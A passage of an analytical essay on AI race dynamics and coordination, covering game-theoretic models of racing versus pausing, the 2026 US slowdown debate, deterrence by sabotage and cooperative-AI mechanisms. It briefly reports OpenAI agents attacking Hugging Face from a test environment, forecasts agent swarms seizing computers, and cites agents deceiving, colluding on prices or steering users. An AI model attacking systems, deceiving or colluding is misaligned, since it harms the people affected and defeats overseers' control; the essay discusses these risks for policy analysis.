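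The essay responds with a simple model. Each state gets 0 if both pause. If at least one races, the winner keeps control of its AI with probability 1 − *q*, gaining *W* while the loser loses *W*. With probability *q* the winner loses control, and both states lose *D*. A state that races while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so it would rather pause too if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Ash's 50% is therefore the right boundary only if doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the boundary is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1%.

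The essay doesn't calculate how much trust the states would need, but the answer follows from its payoffs. Racing adds (1 − *q*)*W* to a state's expected payoff whatever the rival does. It adds the danger, *qD*, only if the rival pauses, because a racing rival has already created that danger. Pausing is therefore better when *p*, the probability that the rival pauses, is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). The table assumes that doom is nine times as bad as victory is good.

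| Chance of losing control | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

The reply shows that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. But when the danger is only just large enough to make the race an assurance game, each state still has to be almost certain that the other will cooperate before it has reason to cooperate itself.

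Abraham, Kavner and Moon find a similar boundary in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared harm of a riskier AGI, and in a coordination game if it doesn't. The model assumes both countries assess the risks in the same way. If one considered the danger small, it would race, and the other would have no reason to wait. For both to wait, each country therefore has to be worried and know that the other is too.

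A large gap between the rivals causes a different problem. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses works more safely and slowly but may still win. A state with a comfortable lead can then pause and still have a good chance of winning, while the state behind may race because it sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. More trust wouldn't help, because the state behind races even when it is sure that the leader has paused.

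When the two states are equally capable, the outcome depends on how bad losing control would be compared with the value of a safe win. If racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low, the formulas imply that both states race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust game. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

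### Telling the two games apart

The research group AI Impacts points out that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not mean that going fast is their best selfish move. They may have misjudged their own interests. The test is whether a party would still race if it knew the others had stopped.

Leaders' statements about the danger are some guide to which game applies. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, 10% is on the boundary between the two games, so it is compatible with either. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as one sign, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

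It would also help to know how long a technical lead lasts. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals copy AI advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up too. If so, developers gain less from racing than it seems, and their situation is more likely to be an assurance game. Researchers could check this by measuring how soon competitors match each new model, though past delays might be a poor guide to what would happen after a sudden leap to superintelligence.

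Public appeals for regulation reveal less, because a company in either game would like its rivals to slow down. A company's offer to let outsiders inspect its work is more informative, because a company that planned to cheat would have good reason to avoid inspection. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an honest company might also refuse in order to protect trade or military secrets.

The most direct evidence on whether the problem is mainly one of trust would come from a pause that rivals could see and believe. In an assurance game, they would slow down as well. Observers would still have to check that a rival that slowed down had enough chips and money to go faster, since a shortage of either could also explain the slowdown.

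## The view that competition serves better than coordination

Supporters of binding rules and those who think trust would be enough both believe that everyone would gain if all competitors held back. Some officials, investors and researchers doubt this. They argue that a foreign rival might not hold back, that competition protects the public better than an agreement would, or that delay would do more harm than it prevents. Others accept the need for restraint but don't think it requires an agreement.

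### Losing the lead to a rival

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day. The next day, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, told the companies to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He opposed an industry-wide slowdown, an official approval process and the exemption from competition law that Amodei had requested.

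In August, Sacks argued against regulation on the grounds that a regulator would make AI models queue for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, 2026). In June, he had also objected to limits on access to the most advanced American models because they could undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

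Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States leads China and should keep its lead, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but said that the people asking for them were warning of things that won't happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". The administration therefore had two reasons not to slow down: it valued the lead, and it did not believe in the danger. These reasons are distinct, because an official who believed in the danger could still refuse to slow down for fear of China.

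Restraint could use up a lead. Suppose, hypothetically, that the United States is eight months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. By then the United States has made eight months' worth of progress in 16 months, which gives it eight extra months for safety work. A country that slows down alone can't gain more extra time than its original lead without falling behind.

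A leader that slows down keeps its lead longer if its rival progresses partly by copying it. If half of China's progress came from copying American advances, halving American speed would cut China's speed by a quarter, and the lead would last 32 months instead of 16.

Amodei believes that coordinated pacing could give developers time without the United States losing its lead. He hopes for "an extra year or two", which would require a lead of that length, a rival that also slows down, or both. His plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments if their compliance can be checked. The best reply to the strategic argument is that it counts against restraint by one side, but not against an agreement that China also keeps. Whether China would keep one is a separate question.

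Kahn also doubts that regulation necessarily makes a country lose its lead. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Neither example is conclusive, since a labelling rule slows a developer much less than a cap on the speed of research would.

Sacks's position also contains a tension. If Anthropic and OpenAI both took his advice and slowed down, the American lead would shrink as much as it would under a rule that slowed them by the same amount. He could answer that companies would slow down only for models they had reason to fear, while an approval process would delay harmless ones too.

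### Competition and product liability

Coordination can harm the public. Companies that sell the same product face a social dilemma, because all of them would earn more if they kept prices high, but each can win customers by charging less. Customers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate. An agreement among AI developers to release fewer or weaker models could likewise benefit the developers and raise prices for everyone else. Sacks accused the developers of wanting to form a cartel.

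Sacks had made the positive case for competition a year earlier, in a post quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He welcomed the competition between five major American developers because he thought it drove innovation and prevented power from concentrating in one company. He expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to offer 80–90% of the capability of the best models at 10–20% of the cost. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument about power in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), presenting wide access to "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments.

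The industry may since have become more concentrated. In September 2026 Sacks himself called it a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic in a Bloomberg interview, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). But Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts Google and xAI among the top four. Spreading access also carries risks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that openly available models can help terrorists as well as small businesses.

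For safety, Sacks relies mainly on product liability, a manufacturer's legal duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product. He told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. The European Union is moving in the same direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that, from 9 December 2026, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence.

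OpenAI's behaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face gives this view some support. The company paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. No agreement with its rivals required this. But the pause came after the attack, and fear of lawsuits may not have been the reason.

Anthropic's growth is weaker evidence. The company warns about AI's dangers more than most of its competitors do, yet its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, so a reputation for caution evidently doesn't prevent commercial success. But Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and customers who buy them aren't necessarily paying for safety.

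The best reply to the liability argument is that some harms are too large for a company to pay for. A company worth $1 trillion might earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It gains by releasing the model early even though society as a whole loses $80 billion on average. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* argues more broadly that large technology companies have long left others to bear costs that they caused.

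Investors may also push companies to move quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Martin therefore expects investors to discourage restraint even if the executives sincerely want it. Altman did say that he would delay OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, so companies can resist this pressure.

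Companies can also compete while following the same rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and all of them must follow food safety rules. The case for competition is therefore stronger against a joint limit on output than against a common safety standard that leaves companies free to compete on everything else.

### The cost of delay

If AI will cure diseases and raise incomes, any delay will harm people. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

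*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by Stanford economist Charles Jones, weighs such benefits against the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, society switches AI on for as long as it likes and then switches it off for good. While AI is on, consumption grows by 10% a year and humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year. When AI is off, both the growth and the added risk stop.

Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current standard of living. One more year with AI adds 10% to consumption, a gain of 0.10 for every year that people go on to live. It also brings a 1% chance of losing each of those years, which costs 0.01 × *v*. It is therefore worth leaving AI on until *v* reaches 10. For a growth rate *g* and a yearly extinction risk *δ*, society should stop when

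*v* = *g*/*δ*.

*v* starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because extra spending benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on the model's key parameter, relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If relative risk aversion equals 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and *v* takes 40 years to reach 10. The table shows this case and two others, calculated with the same formula.

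| Relative risk aversion | Years with AI on | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Jones was surprised by the first row. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), quotes him as saying that such people would accept "a one-in-three chance of killing everyone". But a modest change in their attitude to wealth cuts the time they would run AI from 40 years to less than five. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 5. Since *v* is already 6, society should never switch AI on.

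Medical progress makes a gamble more attractive, because people then risk years of life to gain more of them. Someone who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about lifespan would accept up to a 20% chance of immediate death in return for ten extra years if they survive.

Jones models how long to use a technology whose yearly risk is fixed. Supporters of a slowdown believe that extra time would lower the risk, so the best reply is to calculate how much a delay would have to lower it. With Jones's growth rate and value of life, people with 40 years left to live and a risk aversion of 1 should accept a one-year delay in growth if it cuts the chance of immediate extinction by about 1.2 percentage points. If their risk aversion is 2, the cut needed is about 0.4 points. Lost medical progress raises these figures by less than one point, because fewer than one person in a hundred dies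 in a typical year. The calculation ignores future generations, whose interests would justify a delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

On these assumptions, someone who puts the total danger at one in a thousand should therefore reject even a year's delay, because even eliminating the danger would not make up for the lost growth. In a later paper, Jones cites experts whose mean estimates of the danger exceed 10%. If they are right and risk aversion is 1, a year's delay would have to remove only about an eighth of the danger to make up for the lost growth.

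It is uncertain whether a year would achieve that. Amodei, who is close to the research, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are an excellent subject for study. The delay might also be milder than opponents fear. Dean Ball, who signed a July 2026 letter by AI workers in favour of pacing, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

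### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain one another through threats. Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state's bid for superintelligence would give its rivals a reason to attack the project, whether they feared its success or a loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a source of restraint, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

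They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

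Past sabotage shows that the threat is plausible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It also says that a stable arrangement would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

Suppose a state gains *V* if its project succeeds and loses *K* if rivals sabotage it. The threat of sabotage makes the project not worth attempting only if the chance of sabotage exceeds *V*/(*V* + *K*). If *V* is nine times *K*, that chance must exceed 90%. Rivals that detect 90% of projects and can stop 90% of those they detect would stop only 81%. They could make up the difference by attacking repeatedly or by threatening something worse than the loss of a data centre, but a worse threat also raises the risk of war.

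Rivals must also be willing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals. These cases suggest that a state may let a rival's project go ahead even when it considers the project a grave threat.

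Dung sees deterrence as promising because it slows both sides instead of speeding them up. But he warns that AI projects may become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which would leave deterrence dependent on missiles alone, a situation he considers dangerously unstable. This is the best reply to the proposal. It also suggests a role for agreements, because rivals can hardly keep data centres open to inspection and understand each other's threats without some cooperation, even if they never sign a treaty.

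### Resilience instead of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the whole debate exaggerates how suddenly AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that an invention affects society only after people have built useful products from it and organisations have changed how they work, and they expect this to take decades for AI. Society would then have time to find and correct problems, as it has with earlier technologies.

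Proponents of this view prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on who may have powerful AI. Restrictions have to hold almost everywhere, because one leaked model or one uncooperative country can defeat them. Defences can work whatever AI an attacker uses. A bank that closes a hole in its software is safer from every attacker, and a hospital with working backups can recover from an attack without knowing who was behind it. Organisations can take such steps without waiting for a rival's promise. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want to track AI chips and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

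The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the idea that slow adoption buys time, because it began in a test environment and didn't depend on how quickly customers adopted a product. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The actual attack did little economic damage, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society can absorb such shocks. But if Amodei's forecast is right, defenders would need to work much faster.

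A second reply is that many defences, such as fixes to widely used free software, are themselves public goods. Building resilience may not require rivals to restrain one another, but it still creates an incentive to free ride.

### Evidence that would count in favour of coordination

Sacks has left some room to change his mind. He admitted that he doesn't see what the companies see in their laboratories, and he would support transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent. He also wrote in 2025 that the healthy competition he described could change. A company profiting from an unsafe release after paying all the damages a court could impose would count against his reliance on market discipline. So would companies that saw a serious danger but carried on because their rivals had not stopped.

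The officials who fear losing to China have not said what evidence would change their minds, but their argument would be much weaker if China slowed its AI development and the United States could verify it. Evidence that Chinese developers depend on copying American models would also weaken the argument.

In Jones's simplest model, a 2% yearly risk of extinction is enough to rule out any use of AI. That risk would be a reason for coordination only if companies or states kept using AI because each counted only part of it. Supporters of deterrence would need an agreement more if rivals could hide their projects or protect them from sabotage. Narayanan and Kapoor would have more reason to favour coordination if serious harm arrived faster than people could build defences, especially if it came from unreleased systems.

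Much of this evidence is available only inside the companies, and the two sides disagree about who should collect it. Amodei has promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic and names the research group METR as an example. Constantin reports that Sacks has questioned METR's independence, so Sacks might not believe its findings even if they supported a slowdown.

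## The view that AI can make cooperation easier

Some researchers expect AI to make agreements easier to reach and enforce, while most people who argue about an AI slowdown assume this will stay about as hard as it is now. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is making it far easier to find people to deal with, negotiate terms and enforce agreements. If so, people could privately settle some conflicts that now need a law.

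### The cooperative AI programme

Much AI research has aimed to make individual systems more intelligent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field that would also help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The field would study four capabilities, which the paper illustrates with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding to realise that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have noticed it, and communication to warn the cars behind it about debris. It needs commitment when another driver will make room only if the car promises to keep moving. The fourth capability is institutions, such as congestion charges, which shape how everybody drives.

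Understanding and communication can be enough for cooperation in an assurance game, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires commitment or an institution that changes the payoffs.

The paper led to a $15 million foundation for such research, according to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. In 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors followed the paper with a comment in *Nature*. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, they called for more work on norms, complex social settings and tools that promote cooperation.

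Much of the basic theory is still missing. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining two research traditions to study how cooperation could arise in large groups, where reciprocity is hard to sustain. Complexity scientists use simple models that they can often solve exactly, but these leave out much of how people think. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning let simulated agents learn by trial and error in richer environments, but the simulations take a lot of computing power and are hard to interpret. The paper would connect the two by replacing the noisy learning process with equations for its average course, so that researchers can work out when a group of learners will move towards cooperation.

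### Putting a price on small harms

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and its neighbours could strike a deal without regulation. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, thinks AI agents could extend such deals to harms that are too small for people to negotiate over. One of his examples is a delivery truck that pays residents for its fumes. With invented numbers, it could work like this for a street of 100 households and a truck that would spend $3 on a detour:

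1. Each household's agent estimates the smallest payment the household would accept for the fumes. The average is 5 cents, and a household with an asthmatic child asks for more.
2. The agents add up these amounts and quote the truck's agent a price of $5.
3. The truck's agent compares $5 with $3 and chooses the detour. At a price of $2, it would have paid, and the households would have shared the money.

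Without agents, arranging each payment would cost far more than 5 cents. The truck therefore uses the street for free, which saves $3 but causes $5 of harm.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut the cost of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. As an example of a small harm that already has a price, they note that agents' visits impose costs on website owners, who can now charge the agents for each visit through the internet company Cloudflare.

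Even when negotiation is easy, a developer who needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood can be blocked by any resident who holds out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that residents privately enter the least they would accept, and that software combines the figures into one offer with the same payment for everyone. He thinks residents would then do best to answer honestly, since an inflated figure could prevent the deal without raising the payment. But if everyone must consent to the same payment, it has to satisfy the most demanding resident, who can therefore raise it by exaggerating. Krier's second safeguard, a tax on the price each resident claims, discourages exaggeration more directly.

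Free riding is also a problem. If truckers had the right to use the street, the residents would have to pay them to stay away, and each resident would gain by understating how much they value clean air. An AI agent that served its user well would understate it too.

Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could organise a market by themselves. Each agent started with one good and had to obtain another. Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. Agents were also allowed to issue IOUs, but these never developed into money. Once the experimenters supplied money and an exchange, every agent obtained the good it needed. More capable agents may do better at barter, but the result suggests that even when bargaining is easy, it still depends on institutions that somebody has to build.

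### Promises that others can inspect

A promise to cooperate only if the other side does would resolve a prisoner's dilemma, provided the other side could rely on it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how players could make such a promise through software. Each player submits a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

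Suppose the two AI companies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma let programs decide when to release their models. The table shows one company's payoff for three possible programs. The "matching" program waits only if the other company's program is an exact copy of it.

| Own program | Rival's program is matching | Rival's program always waits | Rival's program always releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
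| Matching | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Always waits | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always releases early | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If both companies submit the matching program, both wait and get 3. If one company switches to any other program, its rival releases early and the company that switched gets at most 1, so neither wants to switch. This makes cooperation an equilibrium, even though the companies play only once and nobody fines them for releasing early. Against every program in the table, the matching program also does at least as well as always releasing early, so a company can submit it without trusting its rival.

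People already make conditional promises without software. Dafoe and colleagues cite a compact in which American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states join.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because a single extra space in the code would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. A more flexible program would have to work out what its opponent will do. In a 2013 tournament, such predictions proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

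Language models are better at predicting a program's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even when the researchers had replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

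That could be accurate enough. Suppose each company's program waits if it classifies the rival's program as also conditional, and that this classification is correct with probability *q*. Two companies with such programs each expect a payoff of 1 + 2*q*. A company that switches to always releasing early expects 4 − 3*q*, because its rival's program sometimes misclassifies it and waits. The conditional program is better if *q* is above 60%. At 84%, a company using it expects 2.68, compared with 1.48 for a company that switches.

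Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The programs in the test above were not written to deceive. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had AI agents write their own programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of agents instructed to deceive.

The program must also control the decision. A company could publish one program and run another, or its executives could overrule the program. Dafoe and colleagues suggest tamper-resistant hardware and contracts that execute automatically, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) warns that such cryptographic tools bring their own security risks. Inspectable promises are therefore better suited to purchases between software agents than to a laboratory's choice of how carefully to test a model.

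### Helping groups find common ground

Before a group can commit to anything, its members have to agree on what they want. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Human Cooperation* describes two tools for reaching agreement. Pol.is, which Taiwan has used to involve the public in making laws, collects and maps the opinions of large groups without letting participants reply directly to one another's comments. Google DeepMind's Habermas machine writes new proposals that are meant to win wide agreement and leave a group less divided.

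Such a mediator could be most useful in an assurance game, where a proposal that everyone publicly supports gives each party a reason to expect the others to cooperate. The Foundation also notes that getting people to adopt such tools and accept the results as legitimate can be a challenge separate from the technology.

### AI agents that copy people

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) asked whether AI agents could make people more willing to contribute to a public good. In their game, five players each contribute one token or nothing. The contributions are multiplied by *r* and split equally, so a player gets back *r*/5 of each token they contribute. Without AI, a player therefore does worse by contributing unless *r* is at least 5.

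Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players, each with its own probability of contributing, and replaced some of each player's four neighbours with AI agents. Players with higher scores were more likely to pass on their strategy to the next generation, with occasional random changes. After 10,000 generations, they compared how often players contributed under three policies for the agents. The table shows an example in which *r* is 3 and two of the four neighbours are AI agents.

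| Policy | What the two agents do | Player's net gain from contributing | Lowest *r* at which contributing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents always cooperate | Always contribute | −0.4 | 5 |
| The player controls the agents | Contribute, because the player tells them to | −0.4 | 5 |
| Agents copy the player | Contribute if the player does | +0.8 | 1.67 |

Agents that always cooperate give the player 1.2 tokens whether or not it contributes. If it contributes its own token, it still gets back only 0.6. Mandatory cooperation therefore raised the total number of contributions without making the simulated people more generous.

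Players who controlled the agents made them contribute, since this cost the players nothing, and went on keeping their own tokens.

Copying changes the player's incentive because its decision now determines three contributions instead of one. If it contributes, it gets back 0.6 from its own token and 1.2 from the agents' tokens, a total of 1.8 for a cost of 1. If it keeps its token, the agents keep theirs too. With *k* neighbours, of whom a share *ρ* are copying agents, contributing pays when

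*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(*ρk* + 1).

With four neighbours, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 if one is a copying agent, and to 1 if all four are. The simulations matched the formula. In effect, the agents practise conditional cooperation, contributing if others do.

The agents in the model copy the player perfectly, but small errors would not matter much. If each of the two agents did the opposite one time in ten, the threshold would rise only from 1.67 to 1.92.

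Who supplies the agents' tokens matters more. The simulation counts only the score of the player whose turn it is, so the agents' contributions lower nobody's score. If the player had to supply the tokens for its two copying agents, contributing would take 3 tokens and return 1.8, and the threshold would go back to 5. If other people owned the agents, those owners would supply the tokens and would prefer agents that never contributed. A regulator would therefore have to require copying, as Hintze and Adami suggest. This requirement would still be a binding rule, although inspecting the design of AI agents may be easier than policing millions of individual choices.

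### Whose agents, and whose bargain

An agent may not serve the person who uses it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a platform from agents that the platform provides, which may steer users towards whatever profits the platform. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents because switching will be very easy. But platforms are already trying to block outside agents, and the more they succeed, the weaker his argument becomes. Even loyal agents can make everyone worse off. Shahidi and colleagues mention job seekers who use AI tools to flood employers with applications, much as authors have flooded the preprint server.

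Bargaining also favours those who start with more money or stronger legal rights. In the truck example, the residents have a right to clean air and the truck takes the detour. Suppose instead that the truck has the right to drive through, and that each household is so poor that it can offer only 1 cent. Together they can offer $1, which is less than the $3 cost of the detour, so the truck drives through even though the harm is the same. Krier accepts that someone has to assign these rights before bargaining begins and leaves this to courts and democratic politics. He also proposes publicly funded agents for people who can't afford them, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions.

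Better commitments can make bargains more unequal. Tennenholtz proved that inspectable programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. For the two AI companies, that minimum is 1. In one such outcome, the first company always waits and the second waits only a third of the time. The first then gets 1, the same as if both had released early, and the second gets about 3.67. If each company commits to the deal that favours itself, they may not reach a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining could fail for such reasons even between superintelligent agents that faithfully serve their owners.

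Successful cooperation can harm outsiders. The matching program would work just as well if "wait" meant "keep prices high". Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may collude without explicit communication between firms. Hintze and Adami imagine a carmaker whose self-driving cars are especially courteous to cars of the same brand.

Dafoe and colleagues still think that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate would usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while improvements in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They present this as a hypothesis, and it depends on the improvements being widely shared. It gives little reason for optimism if a few firms or governments get the best agents first.

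Krier concedes that bargaining can't resolve some dangers. Someone who plans to release a deadly pathogen isn't interested in a deal, so Krier leaves such threats to the state. He also acknowledges that no outside authority can hold a government to its promises. He hopes that public records of what agents negotiate would make breaking those promises politically damaging, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage from AI might accept the political damage.

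## Whether private gains from deploying AI come at common cost

People who use AI usually gain from it, or they would stop. They have a reason to want joint restraint only if those gains cause harm that the users as a group would pay to avoid. Suppose each of *N* users gains *b* from using AI, and each person's use does harm worth *h*, which falls equally on all *N*. A user bears only *h*/*N* of the harm from their own use. If everyone uses AI, each person gains *b* and suffers *h*. A social dilemma therefore exists when

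*h*/*N* < *b* < *h*.

Suppose 100 people each gain $10 from using AI, and the harm from each person's use is shared equally among them. Each person bears only a hundredth of the harm they cause, so they will use AI as long as that harm totals less than $1,000. This creates a dilemma only if the harm from each person's use exceeds $10, because everyone would then be better off if nobody used AI. Below $10, everyone is better off with AI despite the harm. If the harm falls on people outside the group, it is an ordinary externality. A government may want to protect the outsiders, but the users themselves gain nothing by restraining one another.

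### Layoffs and lost customers

In March 2026, economists published a model that applies this reasoning to layoffs. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. Two quantities decide the outcome:

- *s* is the saving on each automated task, which equals the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI.
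- *ℓ* is the amount of sales that all the firms together lose for each automated task. It equals *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the firms' products, and *η* is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits.

Suppose automating a task saves a firm *s* but reduces total sales by *ℓ*, spread equally across *N* firms. The firm that automates bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss, so it profits if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*. But if *s* is less than *ℓ*, all the firms lose when they all automate.

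Suppose ten firms each pay $100 for a task that AI can do for $60, so *s* is $40. Workers spend 80% of their income on the firms' products and recover a quarter of their lost pay, so *ℓ* is 0.8 × 0.75 × $100, or $60. The table shows how one firm's profit per task changes compared with when no firm automates.

| Own choice | Nine rivals keep their workers | Nine rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep workers | 0 | −$54 |
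| Automate | +$34 | −$20 |

The firm gains $34 more by automating, whatever its rivals do. But when all ten firms automate, each is $20 per task worse off than at the start, and workers have lost income too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the firms may keep automating even if they fully understand the problem.

Real firms rarely automate everything at once, because some tasks are harder to hand over than others. The model allows for this with an integration cost that rises with the share of tasks a firm automates, at a rate *k*. Each firm then automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference between the two is

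*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

In this version, some automation can be good for the firms, but competition makes them automate too much. Even someone who cared only about profits would want less automation.

### More competitors and better AI

If workers recover three quarters of their lost pay instead of a quarter, *ℓ* falls to $20. With *k* at $100, the firms would jointly do best by automating 20% of their tasks. A monopolist would choose that share because it bears the entire loss of sales. Two firms would each automate 30%, ten firms 38%, and a very large number of firms close to 40%. The model therefore predicts that excess automation is greatest in industries with many small firms.

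Cheaper AI raises the actual and best shares of automated work equally, so it doesn't widen the gap between them. AI that produces more than the worker it replaces does widen the gap, because a firm can then also hope to take customers from its rivals. If one of ten equal firms raises its output by 20%, its share of sales goes from 10% to 11.8%. This prospect makes every firm automate more, but if all ten raise their output by 20%, each still has 10% of sales.

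Customers, however, now get 20% more goods for the same money. The economists acknowledge that their measure of welfare omits this gain because it counts money, not goods. So better AI makes the contest between firms more wasteful in the model, but it could still make society richer.

### Which policies change a firm's decision

The economists test several policies by asking whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income would leave the $34 advantage in the ten-firm example unchanged, because it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. It would protect people's living standards, but the extra sales could attract new firms and widen the gap. A tax on profits also fails. A 50% rate would cut the $34 to $17, which is still a reason to automate.

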